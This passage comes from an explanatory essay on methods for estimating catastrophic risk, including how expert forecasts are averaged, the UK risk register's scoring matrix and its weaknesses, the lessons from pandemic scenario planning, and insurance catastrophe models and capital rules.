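| X | 1%, 2%, 2%, 2%, 3% | 2% | 2% |
| Y | 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5%, 1.2%, 20% | 0.5% | 4.4% |

A catalogue that reports medians will rank X four times as high as Y, while one that reports means will rank Y more than twice as high as X, entirely because one expert put Y at 20%. The mean makes sense for someone who thinks each expert is equally likely to be right, because a one-in-five chance that the true figure is 20% is worth worrying about. The median makes sense for someone who suspects that extreme answers are usually mistakes, because it would stay the same even if the fifth expert said 90%.

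Evidence about the experts' track records could help with this choice, but there is hardly any for extinction. The choice then becomes a question of inductive risk, that is, whether it would be worse to ignore a lone warning that was correct or to spend money on one that was wrong.

The choice of average makes a large difference with real answers too. An EA Forum analysis of the *dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* from the tournament converts them to yearly risks. For AI, the median is 0.0129% and the mean is 0.12%, about nine times as high. The geometric mean, the *n*th root of the product of *n* answers, is lower still, at 0.0055%. The analysis leaves out seven participants who gave AI extinction a probability of exactly zero, on the grounds that such answers are nonsensical. Most people who study these risks would agree, but leaving those participants out was still a judgment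 about whose answers should count, and including even one of them would have made the geometric mean zero.

### Unknown hazards and caution

Ord includes a row for unforeseen dangers, which raises his total. If he had left out that row and the one for "other" risks of human origin, and the remaining hazards were independent, his total would be about 1 in 7.5 instead of 1 in 6. The tournament's organisers asked separately about extinction from any cause, and the superforecasters' median of 1% is about twice the sum of their medians for the named hazards. The difference may be their allowance for unknown hazards, but it may also arise because the medians for separate hazards need not add up to the median for the total.

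Some authors deliberately err on one side. Alexey Turchin argues that safety planning should use the earliest date at which human-level AI might arrive, not the median forecast. Hellman erred on the other side, openly choosing evidence for his nuclear estimate that would not make him look "alarmist". Both may have had good reasons, but the difference between a cautious figure for one hazard and a reassuring figure for another reflects the authors' choices more than the hazards. It would be better to publish a best estimate for each hazard and add any margin of safety afterwards, where readers can see it.

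A best estimate should also come with an indication of how much it might change. Rougier (2019), in *Confidence in risk assessments*, suggests asking experts for the range in which they are 90% sure their own estimate will lie in five years. If an expert's estimate is 1% and the range is 0.8% to 1.2%, this suggests a government would learn little by waiting. If the range is instead 0.1% to 10%, the government may have a reason to fund more research first.

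Users of these estimates can also check whether their decision depends on which forecasters they believe. Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) asks whether the benefits of faster scientific progress outweigh the danger of new biological weapons. Clancy treats the tournament as the best available source on biological catastrophes, and his answer depends considerably on whether he uses the superforecasters' figures or the experts'.

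## How government registers turn scenarios into scores

A government that wants to compare floods with cyberattacks needs a procedure that works for hazards with long records and for hazards with none. Britain's is one of the best documented. Officials score every risk in the July 2026 register from 1 to 5 for likelihood and from 1 to 5 for impact. To do so, they decide how bad a version of each disaster to imagine, how to weigh deaths against lost money, and at what point to stop distinguishing between disasters by size.

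### From a department's scenario to the matrix

The department or agency that owns a risk writes a reasonable worst-case scenario, then estimates the chance that it will happen at least once in a set period and the harm it would do. Panels of specialists from government, industry, charities, universities and local bodies question the assumptions and look for inconsistent scores. Finally, officials plot the risk on a risk matrix, with likelihood on one axis and impact on the other. Officials used to assess risks in occasional large rounds but now update their assessments continually, according to a UK Government progress report on resilience (2026).

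The UK Covid-19 Inquiry has published the internal guide to the 2019 assessment. To be included, an accident or natural hazard generally needed at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the next year. The three-kilometre asteroid that Willis and colleagues expect once every ten million years is a hundred times too unlikely to qualify, while the supereruption they expect every 15,000 years is likely enough. Officials could also leave out a risk because they had too little evidence to assess it, or because a more likely risk would have a similar impact. These rules suit a planning document, but together they can exclude many of the unprecedented disasters that most worry existential-risk scholars.

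According to the 2019 guide, officials use a reasonable worst case for every risk so that they never compare the best case of one hazard with the worst case of another. The definition excludes "highly unlikely" versions of a hazard but gives no number, which leaves officials a lot of discretion. In the 2023 and 2025 registers, "highly unlikely" is also the label for a 5–25% chance. The phrase must have a different meaning in the definition, because many of the register's scenarios are less likely than that.

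Suppose that over five years Britain has a 20% chance of a storm that kills at least 30 people, a 3% chance of one that kills at least 300 and a 0.5% chance of one that kills at least 2,000. All three are points on the same Kaplan and Garrick curve, and a department could defend any of them as its scenario. On the British scales, the first scores 4 for likelihood and 2 for impact, the second 3 and 4, and the third 2 and 5. The underlying risk is the same, so the scores depend on how extreme a storm the department chooses, and that choice depends on how much it would regret being unprepared.

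For accidents and natural hazards, departments estimate likelihood from data, models and expert analysis. For attacks, they weigh the attackers' intent and capability against the target's vulnerability. To assess impact under the 2019 guide, departments filled in a spreadsheet of indicators, such as deaths, evacuations, fuel shortages and public outrage, each scored from 0 to 5. A Cabinet Office tool then converted the answers into an overall score.

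Officials also rate their confidence in each score. In the 2023 and 2025 registers, the page for each risk shows the uncertainty as lines extending from the risk's dot. The main matrix, which most readers probably look at first, leaves these lines out.

### The open-ended top band

The table gives the published bands. Likelihood and impact are scored separately, so a risk may score 2 on one and 5 on the other.

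| Score | Chance in the assessment period | Deaths | Economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Over 25% | Over 1,000 | Tens of billions |

The UK Government's *National Risk Register* (2023) and *National Risk Register 2025* (2025) both give these figures for deaths and costs. The 2026 edition seems to keep them. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK’s National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes a new entry's impact as "moderate", the label for a score of 3, meaning up to 200 deaths and a cost of hundreds of millions of pounds.

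The top band for deaths, which scores 5, has no upper limit. In the register's pandemic scenario, half the population falls ill and 2.5% of those people die, or about 840,000. An accident that killed 1,001 people would get the same score for deaths. If officials had added more bands, each reaching five times as high as the last, the pandemic would score 9 and the death of everyone in Britain would score 11. The money scale also has no band above tens of billions of pounds, so a loss of a trillion pounds would still score 5.

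The threshold for the top band is also a choice. The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) uses a similar scale in its register of health emergencies, the *Health Security Risk Assessment (HSRA)* (2026), but its catastrophic band for deaths starts at 5,001. A disease that killed 3,000 people would therefore be rated "significant" on the agency's scale and catastrophic on the national one.

Scales like these also imply a price for a life. On the national scale, a disaster moves from band 1 to band 2 when it kills more than 8 people or costs £10 million, which implies about £1.25 million per death. The top band starts at 1,000 deaths or £10 billion, which implies £10 million per death. The implied price doubles at each step because the threshold for deaths rises fivefold and the threshold for money tenfold, so a death counts for more relative to money in larger disasters. This seems to be a side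 effect of using round numbers. These figures assume that deaths and money count equally in the overall score, which officials have not confirmed.

The words attached to the likelihood bands can also mislead. Infosecurity Magazine quotes the 2026 edition as also labelling a 5–25% chance "highly unlikely", but the UK government's guide to that edition calls the same band "High". Both labels are defensible, since 10% is a low probability in ordinary speech and a high one for a national disaster. But a reader who sees only the second may overestimate the chance. BCI's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), an article from a professional body for people who plan for business disruption, says that a pandemic has "a high likelihood of occurring".

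### Seven kinds of harm and one score

Officials assess harm to human welfare, essential services, the economy, security, the environment and international relations, as well as effects on public behaviour. They then need to reduce these seven scores to one, but the 2023 and 2025 registers and the 2026 guide give no formula for doing so. The two registers report only that officials "combined" the scores, while the guide describes impact as "driven by the most severe consequences" across the seven dimensions.

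The rule for combining scores can reverse a ranking. Suppose one disaster scores 5 for essential services and 0 on the other six dimensions, while another scores 3 on all seven. If officials average the scores, the first disaster gets 0.7 and the second gets 3. If they take the highest score, the first gets 5 and the second still gets 3. No study of disasters can settle whether extreme harm of one kind should rank above moderate harm of every kind. UKHSA takes an average. It reports that its impact scores differ slightly from the national register's even when both use the same scenario, because some of the measures differ.

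The entry for water failure suggests that the 2026 wording describes a method close to taking the highest of the seven dimension scores. The failure of water infrastructure moved from the lowest impact band in the 2025 register to the highest in 2026, a change officials attribute to new analysis of the effects on essential services. If the overall score were an average of the seven dimensions, raising one of them from 1 to 5 would have added less than 0.6. Either many other scores rose as well, or the worst consequence now counts for much more than the rest.

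The same service can get different scores depending on what disrupts it. Losing the water supply scores 3 in one entry and 5 in another. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the new entry for a cyberattack on water infrastructure has a moderate impact, although recovery could take several months. The scenarios presumably differ in how many people lose their water.

Some choices about what counts as harm are easier to see. For example, public outrage is a separate indicator, so a terrorist attack can score higher than a train crash with the same number of victims. Some people would object that anger is a poor guide to harm, while others would reply that a government also has to deal with a frightened or furious public.

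Officials also score mainly domestic harm, even when the disaster happens abroad. That probably helps explain why, on the 2026 matrix, a nuclear miscalculation that does not involve Britain or its allies shares a cell with heatwaves and river flooding, with a likelihood score of 3 and an impact score of 4. A British planner may reasonably ask what such an exchange would do to food prices and travellers. But the score is a poor measure of how bad a nuclear war would be, because it includes hardly any of the victims.

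### Two time periods on one axis

Officials estimate the likelihood of accidents and natural hazards over a five-year period but of attacks over two years, because attackers can change their plans and abilities quickly. They plot both sets of likelihoods on the same axis, and the 2023 and 2025 registers describe them as comparable.

If the risk stays constant, a two-year probability *p*₂ converts to a five-year probability *p*₅ by this formula:

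*p*₅ = 1 − (1 − *p*₂)^(5/2)

A 3% chance over two years is equivalent to about 7.3% over five. An attack with that probability falls in the 1–5% band because attacks are scored over two years, but an accident equally likely in any given year is scored over five and falls one band higher, at 5–25%. The same happens with any attack whose two-year chance is between about 2% and 5%. Readers who compare the positions of attacks and accidents will therefore tend to underrate attacks.

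A two-year figure is not comparable with a five-year one, but officials could plot the average chance per year for both. They could fairly argue that the risk of attack changes over time and that a five-year forecast of terrorism would be mostly guesswork, which is a good reason not to publish one.

### The faults of risk matrices

Many organisations, from highway builders to counter-terrorism agencies, use risk matrices, but few have tested whether the matrices improve decisions. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, examined their mathematics and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. One reason is that very different hazards can fall in the same cell. On the British scales, a 1% chance of 201 deaths shares a cell with a 5% chance of 1,000 deaths, although the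 expected deaths are about 2 and 50 respectively, and hazards that share a cell in the top row can differ without limit.

A matrix can also put two risks in the wrong order. Suppose hazard A has a 6% chance of killing 210 people and hazard B has a 4.9% chance of killing 1,000. Both have the same impact score, but A has a higher likelihood score, so A looks like the greater risk. Yet B's expected deaths are almost four times as high, at 49 against 12.6. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) describes an example from Cox and colleagues in which a matrix from an American military standard reverses the order of two fuel leaks in this way.

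Cox's harshest finding is that a matrix can be "worse than useless" for hazards whose likelihood falls as their severity rises, meaning that a manager would do better to choose at random. For example, a matrix might have two bands on each axis, with likelihood and damage both measured from 0 to 1 and the line between low and high at 0.5. A hazard with a likelihood of 0.4 and damage of 0.35 is low on both axes, so it gets the lowest rating. One with a likelihood of 0.7 and damage of 0.05 is high on one axis, so it gets a middle rating. But the expected damage is 0.14 for the first and 0.035 for the second. If likelihood and damage add up to 0.75 for every hazard, as they do for these two, every low-rated hazard has a higher expected damage than every middle-rated one.

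National registers may well contain this pattern, since very large disasters are usually rarer than small ones. The British matrix has more cells than the two-by-two grid, so its errors should be less extreme. But a more severe scenario is normally less likely, so choosing one moves the risk along the diagonal where Cox's problem is worst.

Cox also argued that the categories alone are not enough to allocate money effectively, because they leave out how much risk each measure would remove. Sorting hazards into the categories also requires interpretation, so two users can give opposite ratings to the same risk. Cox advised people to use matrices with caution and to explain carefully the judgments they contain.

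The usual defence is that a national register is for planning, not budgeting, and the 2019 guide supports this. Officials used the matrix to sort risks by colour. Red risks were likely to need their own plans, while generic plans were suitable for lesser ones. It hardly matters for this purpose whether a red risk would kill 5,000 people or 500,000, because both need a plan. Hospital managers who want to know how many beds to prepare can check the scenario for an estimate of how many patients would need hospital care.

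This defends the matrix well as a sorting device, but people also use it to decide where to direct effort and money. The British government lists the country's "most significant" risks based on likelihood and impact, and tells businesses they can use the scores to prioritise actions. UKHSA goes further and suggests that its impact scores can inform how resources are allocated. Writing a specific plan also takes money and staff time, so even the choice between a red and an amber rating is partly a budget decision. The defence would be stronger if officials printed expected or worst-case deaths beside the scores for the largest risks, where the matrix is least informative.

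### The pandemic entry

The pandemic and water failure are the only two risks in the most serious occupied cell on the 2026 matrix, with a catastrophic impact and a likelihood of 5–25%. The Department of Health and Social Care owned the pandemic risk in 2022, according to an internal assessment sheet that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published.

The 2023 public entry uses almost the same scenario as the internal sheet. The Cabinet Office describes an "unmitigated respiratory pandemic with an unassumed transmission route", in which 4% of people with symptoms need hospital care and the emergency lasts at least nine months. The word "respiratory" is not in the internal sheet's version of that sentence. Adding it seems to narrow the scenario, because respiratory diseases mostly spread through the air or close contact, and the purpose of leaving the route open was to prepare for other routes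 too.

UKHSA has adapted the 2025 register's scenario for pandemic influenza and added detail. In its version, about 33.5 million people fall ill in several waves over two years. About 1.3 million need hospital care, a quarter of them at the highest level of critical care. The economy loses £1.9 trillion, more than half of Britain's annual output, and children miss 270 million days of school.

The likelihood score is harder to trace. In 2018 a senior official told the incoming health secretary, Matt Hancock, that the chance of an influenza pandemic was 3% a year, because there had been three in the twentieth century, and that the reasonable worst case was 750,000 deaths. A 3% yearly chance is about 14% over five years, well inside the 5–25% band. But the 3% covers influenza pandemics of any size, while the 750,000 deaths are for a very severe one. Only the 1918 pandemic came close to that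 scale. If one pandemic in three is that bad, the chance of the worst case is 1% a year and 4.9% over five years, which is in the next band down.

Officials may have better grounds for the current score, since they now define likelihood as the chance of the worst-case scenario itself. But the briefing shows how easy it is to exaggerate a risk by combining the frequency of an ordinary disaster with the harm of an extreme one.

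The scenario also leaves out worse pandemics. It implies the death of about 1.25% of the population, an eighth of the 10% threshold that many scholars use for a global catastrophe. A disease that made half the country ill would need to kill one patient in five to reach that threshold. The scenario therefore provides little information about the engineered pandemics in Ord's table. The register could not show the difference with a higher impact score, because the pandemic scenario already has the maximum.

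An "unmitigated" scenario excludes the effects of the government's own response. This makes the scenario simpler and gives planners a figure for what might happen if everything failed. But it leaves out how many of the deaths could be prevented by lockdowns, testing and vaccines, and what those measures would cost. In April 2022 a government board on pandemics noted that the assessments still had no full analysis of such measures, although lockdown had contributed to a 25% fall in GDP between February and April 2020.

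### Preparing for the wrong pandemic

"The UK prepared for the wrong pandemic," the chair of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) concluded in a statement published with its first report. British officials had ranked pandemic influenza as the country's most significant civil emergency risk since 2005. They had expected a disaster at least as deadly as COVID-19 and had given it their highest priority, so the failure did not come from underestimating the harm.

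The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report* traces part of the problem to the choice of scenarios. In 2019 the assessment had only two for human infectious disease:

| | Pandemic influenza | Emerging infectious disease |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 820,000 | 200 |
| Casualties | 32.8 million | 2,000 |
| Countermeasures | None assumed | Contact tracing contains the outbreak |

The influenza scenario has 4,100 times as many deaths as the scenario for other new diseases, which officials based on the SARS outbreak of 2002 and 2003. Health authorities managed to contain that outbreak, and officials had no scenario for a new disease other than influenza that spread across the world. The expert committee that advised on the smaller scenario called such an outbreak probable but warned that it could not estimate the likelihood or impact of anything beyond that. The assessment still represented the risk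 with a single figure of 200 deaths.

Officials also assumed that contact tracing would stop the emerging disease but that there would be no response to influenza. Part of the difference in deaths between the two scenarios therefore came from these assumptions rather than from the diseases. Officials used a reasonable worst case for every risk so that the risks would be comparable, but these two were not comparable because they assumed different responses.

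These choices affected what the government prepared. The influenza scenario assumed widespread illness was inevitable, so planners concentrated on coping with the sick and the dead. The smaller scenario needed contact tracing only for an outbreak of 2,000 people, and neither scenario gave planners a reason to prepare mass testing, large-scale tracing or quarantine. Hancock called it a failure of "doctrine" to assume that a pandemic could not be mitigated. Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, accepted that officials had thought too little about stopping a pandemic, but considered it sensible to have a plan for when everything else failed.

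Katharine Hammond, who had run the Cabinet Office's emergency planning unit, defended the approach, telling the inquiry that officials could not plan for everything and lacked the capacity to write several pandemic scenarios. The system relied on building general capabilities and adapting them quickly. The inquiry accepted that no government can foresee everything, but it rejected the description of COVID-19 as a "black swan", an event beyond reasonable expectation. It found that after SARS and MERS, another coronavirus outbreak was foreseeable, even at pandemic scale.

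The missing scenario looks more obvious in hindsight than it was, since experts across the Western world had also considered influenza the greatest threat. The inquiry's criticism still seems right, because officials only needed to ask what would happen if another disease spread as easily as influenza, not to predict COVID-19. Adding a third scenario would have cost far less than the equipment and plans it might have led to.

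In 2022 the government replaced the influenza scenario with a more general pandemic one, and the 2026 guide refers to an unknown "disease X". The government has also promised to make variations of each risk more prominent. In an update, the UK Government (2025) announced a review of the method for late 2025 and a pilot that would consider a wider range of scenarios alongside the country's ability to respond to them.

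UKHSA already uses two pandemic scenarios. One is the influenza case, and in the other a new coronavirus kills 100,000 people in its first year and a vaccine takes about three months to develop. UKHSA has no scenario for a pandemic that spreads through sex or blood, and concedes that this may skew its results towards respiratory diseases. It also declined to score disease X separately because it did not consider its method suitable for an entirely hypothetical threat.

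### Dutch, Swiss and Canadian methods

ANV's *National Risk Assessment of the Kingdom of the Netherlands 2022* (2022) comes from a network of analysts at the public health institute, a research organisation, a foreign-affairs institute, an economics consultancy, the justice ministry's research centre and both intelligence services. They work at the request of the national coordinator for security and counterterrorism. Because the departments responsible for each hazard do not produce the assessment, they have less opportunity to make their own risks look better or worse, though the analysts still work for the state.

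The network publishes its method separately, in the *Leidraad risicobeoordeling* (ANV, 2022). The assessment starts from six national security interests, which RIVM, the public health institute, lists on its website. They include territorial security, physical safety and economic security. Analysts ask how much a scenario would damage each interest.

When the Dutch government adopted this approach in 2007, its analysts used multi-criteria analysis, a technique in which each kind of harm has an explicit weight. The overall impact of a scenario is

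*V* = *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ

where each *v* is the score on one criterion and each *w* is the weight of that criterion. The analysts used more than one set of weights and tested how much the results depended on them.

Suppose a register scores hazards on two criteria, harm to physical safety and harm to the economy. An epidemic scores 0.9 and 0.1, and a banking collapse scores 0.3 and 0.8. With equal weights, the collapse is slightly worse, at 0.55 to 0.5. If physical safety has a weight of 0.7 and the economy 0.3, the epidemic is worse, at 0.66 to 0.45. If officials publish the weights instead of reporting only that they combined the scores, anyone who disagrees with the ranking can see which weight to dispute. Publishing the weights does not settle the argument, but people with different values can agree that a hazard is serious if it ranks near the top under every reasonable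 set.

Switzerland's Federal Office for Civil Protection converts different kinds of harm into money and adds them up. The total has no top band, so 800,000 deaths count 800 times as much as 1,000. The value assigned to each death can decide a ranking. Suppose an earthquake kills 1,000 people and does 2 billion francs of damage, while a power failure kills nobody and costs 9 billion. At 5 million francs per death, the earthquake totals 7 billion and ranks below the power failure, but at 10 million it totals 12 billion and ranks above it.

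The objection that it is offensive to put a price on life applies to the British scale as well as the Swiss method, because the British scale has implied prices that are harder to find. A better objection to the Swiss method is that some harms are very difficult to price. Economists can ask people what they would pay to reduce their chance of dying in an accident, but it is much less clear what anyone would pay to keep public trust in the courts.

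Canada relies more on discussion. According to Public Safety Canada's *National Risk Profile Methodology*, participants discuss each kind of impact with a facilitator and then vote on its order of magnitude, from "limited" to "catastrophic". Specialists in the hazard rate its likelihood from historical data, and further discussion refines their ratings. Voting shows that the severity scores are partly judgments, but it also makes the choice of participants more important, since firefighters and economists may weigh a wildfire differently. The main ratings cover the next five years, as in Britain, and a separate exercise covers how each risk will change over 30 years.

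## How insurance catastrophe models turn events into losses

A government register usually gives each risk one scenario and a harm score from 1 to 5. That is too coarse for an insurer, which has to set a price for each customer and estimate its total claims if one storm hit thousands of its policies. Catastrophe models simulate thousands of events and express every loss in money, so they don't need broad bands or an open-ended top score, but they include only insured harm.

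### From a simulated storm to a claim

The NAIC's *Catastrophe Modeling Primer* (2024), a guide for American state insurance regulators, divides a model into four modules. The hazard module contains a catalogue of simulated events, each with a size, a path and a yearly rate, which is how often modellers expect it on average. Modellers build the catalogue from past events and physics, so it includes storms that could happen but never have. The Financial Protection Forum's *Catastrophe Risk Models* (2025), a training text, describes catalogues of tens or hundreds of thousands of plausible events and warns that they are not forecasts. Each event also has a footprint, which gives its intensity, such as gust speed or water depth, at every place it reaches.

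The exposure module holds the insurer's data on each building, including its location, value, age and materials. If the age is missing, the model fills in a typical one for the area. If the insurer knows only the postcode, the results for floods and wildfires may be very inaccurate, because these hazards vary greatly over short distances. The vulnerability module then applies a damage function, which gives the average share of a building's value that an event of a given intensity would destroy. Finally, the financial module applies the policy's terms, such as the deductible (the part of a loss that the customer pays) and the limit (the most the insurer will pay).

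Suppose a simulated hurricane with a yearly rate of 0.2% brings gusts of 200 kilometres an hour to a wooden house worth $300,000. The damage function gives an average loss of 20% at that speed, or $60,000. With a $10,000 deductible, the insurer pays $50,000, so this storm adds 0.2% of $50,000, or $100 a year, to the expected cost of the policy. If the owner fastens the roof more firmly and average damage falls to 8%, the insurer pays $14,000 and the storm adds $28 a year. This example ignores the spread of possible damage around the average, which a real model includes.

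The model repeats the calculation for every event and every building. Modellers also allow for demand surge, the rise in building costs when thousands of owners need repairs at the same time. The result is a long version of Kaplan and Garrick's table, with a scenario, a rate and a loss on each line.

### Average annual loss and exceedance probability

Insurers summarise the table with a few standard measures. The average annual loss is the sum of every event's loss *Lᵢ* multiplied by its yearly rate *pᵢ*:

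AAL = *p*₁*L*₁ + *p*₂*L*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*L*ₙ

The exceedance probability from Kaplan and Garrick's curve, written EP(*x*), is here the chance that losses in a year are greater than *x*. The return period is its inverse:

RP(*x*) = 1 / EP(*x*)

A loss with a return period of 100 years has a 1% chance of being exceeded in any given year, so a region can suffer two such losses in consecutive years.

Suppose an insurer faces three possible disasters, at most one of which can happen in a year. A storm has a 1% chance and would cost 100, a flood has a 0.4% chance and would cost 500, and an earthquake has a 0.05% chance and would cost 10,000. The average annual loss is 1 + 2 + 5 = 8, and the earthquake accounts for 5 of it.

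| Loss | Yearly chance of a greater loss | Return period |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.45% | 69 years |
| 100 | 0.45% | 222 years |
| 500 | 0.05% | 2,000 years |
| 10,000 | 0 | None |

A year can contain several disasters, so modellers calculate two curves. One gives the chance that the loss from the year's largest event exceeds a given amount, and the other gives the chance that the year's total loss does. If two storms cost $60 million each, the total exceeds $100 million, but neither storm's loss does. The difference matters to an insurer whose reinsurance pays only when the loss from a single event is large enough.

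### The European 1-in-200 rule

European Union law requires an insurer to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst 0.5% of years. EIOPA's *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement* defines this amount as the Value-at-Risk at 99.5% confidence over one year, which is the smallest amount *x* for which EP(*x*) is no more than 0.5%. The law applies this rule to all "quantifiable risks" together, including bad investments, but for simplicity this example assumes that the three disasters are the insurer's only risks.

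The chance of a loss greater than 0 is 1.45%, which is too high. The chance of a loss greater than 100 is 0.45%, which is low enough, so the insurer needs capital of 100. The requirement would still be 100 if the earthquake cost a million instead of 10,000, or if it could not happen at all. But if the chance of the flood rose from 0.4% to 0.46%, the chance of a loss greater than 100 would be 0.51% and the requirement would jump to 500.

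An alternative is to average the losses in the worst 0.5% of years. These consist of all the earthquake years, all the flood years and enough storm years to make up the remaining 0.05%:

(0.05 × 10,000 + 0.4 × 500 + 0.05 × 100) / 0.5 = 1,410

This measure, tail Value-at-Risk, is 14 times the Value-at-Risk and comes mostly from the earthquake. Swiss regulators use a version that averages the worst 1% of years, which would give 755.

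The 1-in-200 rule is easier to defend than the example suggests. The rule exists to make insolvency rare, and insurers pay for capital whether or not a disaster happens. If investors want 5% a year on the money they tie up, the 9,900 of extra capital needed to survive the earthquake would cost customers 495 a year, to cover an expected loss of 5. The tail average also depends heavily on the earthquake's probability, which is the figure modellers know least about. Halving that probability would lower the average from 1,410 to 915, while the Value-at-Risk would stay at 100.

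The 1-in-200 rule is a poor guide to which disasters matter most. A supervisor can use it to judge how often an insurer might fail, but not how much customers would lose if it did. Choosing 1 in 200 is also a value judgment about how much people should pay now for protection against a rare failure, and other authorities have chosen differently.

### Four models of the Texas coast

The Texas Windstorm Insurance Association (TWIA), which the state set up to insure coastal property, publishes the results of running four commercial models on the same policies. The table gives the figures from TWIA's *Estimated Aggregate Annual Losses* for buildings it insured in November 2025. These figures use the modellers' view of near-term hurricane activity.

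| Model | Average annual loss | 1-in-100-year loss | 1-in-1,000-year loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verisk Touchstone | $491 million | $8.5 billion | $22.4 billion |
| RMS RiskLink | $413 million | $6.8 billion | $21.0 billion |
| Impact Forecasting ELEMENTS | $345 million | $5.8 billion | $15.9 billion |
| Cotality RQE | $325 million | $5.9 billion | $14.6 billion |

The highest figure in each column is about one and a half times the lowest, although hurricanes are among the hazards that modellers have studied longest. Model updates can also move the estimates in different directions. Over the previous year, the insured value of the properties rose by 12%, but Verisk's estimate of the average annual loss rose by 19% and Cotality's fell by 1%, because both firms had also updated their models.

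To turn these results into one number, TWIA's board has to choose how much weight to give each model, whether to use near-term or long-term storm rates, and whether to add the cost of handling claims. *2026 Funding* (Murphy, 2025), a memo by the association's chief actuary, shows how often the weights have changed. The board gave half the weight to RMS and half to Verisk for 2021, a quarter to each of the four models for 2022, all of it to RMS for 2023, and three-quarters to RMS and a quarter to Verisk for 2024. For 2025 it left Verisk out and gave half the weight to Impact Forecasting.

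For 2026, the models with the highest and lowest results each got a weight of 20%, and the other two got 30% each, according to Insurance Business' *TWIA caps 2026 catastrophe protection*. With long-term storm rates and 15% added for claims costs, the 1-in-50-year loss comes to $4.3 billion, which TWIA adopted. The 2025 weights would have given about $4.0 billion, and the 2021 weights about $4.9 billion.

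The state legislature's choice of standard made a bigger difference. Until 2025 the law required enough funding to cover a 1-in-100-year loss, about $7.1 billion by the board's latest method. Lowering the standard to a 1-in-50-year loss reduced the required funding by about $2.8 billion, roughly three times the difference between the $4.0 billion and $4.9 billion that the two older sets of weights would give.

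Anyone can check this arithmetic because Texas requires TWIA to disclose the weights and the models' versions, assumptions and results. The Texas Department of Insurance has the filing. Another rule bars TWIA from buying reinsurance from a company that helped run the models, since a reinsurer would gain from a high loss estimate.

The results also show the limits of simulation. In the version of Verisk's model that Murphy presents, the 1-in-10,000-year loss is $27.16 billion, and so is the average of all losses at least that bad. The catalogue has 10,000 simulated years, so both figures come from the single worst year. A longer catalogue would probably include worse years, but it would still omit any kind of disaster the modellers had left out.

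### Whose losses count

Verisk's *2026 Global Modeled Catastrophe Losses Report* (2026) puts the world's average insured loss from natural disasters at $171 billion a year. It also estimates total economic losses, including uninsured ones, and the distribution of risk around the world looks quite different under the two measures.

| Region | Insured loss per year | Share of insured total | Economic loss per year | Share of economic total |
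|---|---|---|---|---|
| North America | $124 billion | 73% | $235 billion | 52% |
| Europe | $24 billion | 14% | $110 billion | 24% |
| Asia | $10 billion | 6% | $71 billion | 16% |
| Latin America | $7 billion | 4% | $23 billion | 5% |
| Oceania | $5 billion | 3% | $11 billion | 2% |

The regional tables have no row for Africa. *Climate change presses on* (2026), the reinsurer Munich Re's review of disasters in 2025, estimates that Africa lost about $3 billion that year. Less than a fifth of that was insured, and almost none of the losses in Mozambique were covered. In emerging economies generally, 80–90% of catastrophe losses are uninsured, according to research by the reinsurer Swiss Re, reported by PreventionWeb.

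Insured loss can be a poor measure of human harm, as two disasters in 2025 show. The Los Angeles wildfires killed 30 people and cost insurers about $40 billion. An earthquake in Myanmar killed about 4,500 people, and insurers paid less than $100 million of the $12 billion in losses. The earthquake killed about 150 times as many people as the fires but cost insurers less than 1/400 as much.

Counting all economic losses would reduce the distortion but not remove it. A family whose $2,000 house collapses may be ruined, but its loss in dollars is a small fraction of the damage to one expensive kitchen in California.

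An insurer counts a death as a loss only if it leads to a claim, for example on a life policy or under an employer's insurance for its workers. Property models leave deaths out. An early death saves money for a company that pays pensions for life.

Insured losses can also fall while people become less secure. In California, 12% of home insurance policies included earthquake cover in 2024, down from 30% in 1994, according to PropertyCasualty360 (2026). Even if the faults and houses had not changed, a model of insured losses would show a smaller earthquake risk because fewer people had cover.

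The probability of a disaster also depends on the period considered. Most property policies last a year, and the European capital rule uses the same period. In the three-disaster example, the earthquake has a 0.05% chance in any year but almost a 5% chance over a century. An insurer can raise its prices or leave the region next year, so it may have little reason to think about the longer period, though the people who live there often have to.

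An insurer's owners also lose nothing more once claims have used up the company's capital. If the company in the example has capital of 1,000, its owners would be no worse off if the earthquake led to claims of 100,000 instead of 10,000. The earthquake therefore adds 0.5 to their average annual loss, not 5. Customers, a guarantee fund or taxpayers bear the rest. An insurer can defend this limit as a normal feature of company law, but a catalogue of global catastrophes has to count what happens after insurers fail.

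### Terrorism, cyberattacks and pandemics

Engineers can calculate what a truck bomb would do to an office block, but the firms that built terrorism models after the attacks of September 2001 had no way to count how often such attacks would happen, so they used judgment. Some asked former intelligence officials and other specialists to assess targets and weapons, a method called expert elicitation. Others used game theory and assumed that attackers weigh the damage they could do at each target against how well it is guarded.

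Unlike a hurricane, a terrorist can respond to defences, so putting barriers around one building may lower its risk but raise the risk to the building next door. Errors in the estimated attack rate also distort the estimated loss. If specialists give an attack a 1 in 50 chance when the true figure is 1 in 500, its contribution to the average annual loss is ten times too high, however accurate the modelling of blast damage is.

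For a cyberattack, the nearest equivalent to a hazard's footprint on a map is the set of customers who use the same software or cloud provider, and an insurer may have only a partial list of them. In 2017 the NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine to companies around the world within hours, so modellers have at least one large event to study. But software and defences have changed so much since then that the past frequency of such attacks is weak evidence about the next few years.

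Life insurers use pandemic models, which simulate outbreaks with different rates of spread and death. Past diseases provide some evidence for both rates, but modellers have only a handful of cases over several centuries from which to estimate how often severe pandemics occur. They must also assume how governments and the public will respond, as British officials did when they wrote their influenza scenario. That assumption may matter more than the virus to an insurer that covers closed restaurants and cancelled events, because a lockdown can cause large claims in a town with few infections.

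### Lloyd's disaster scenarios

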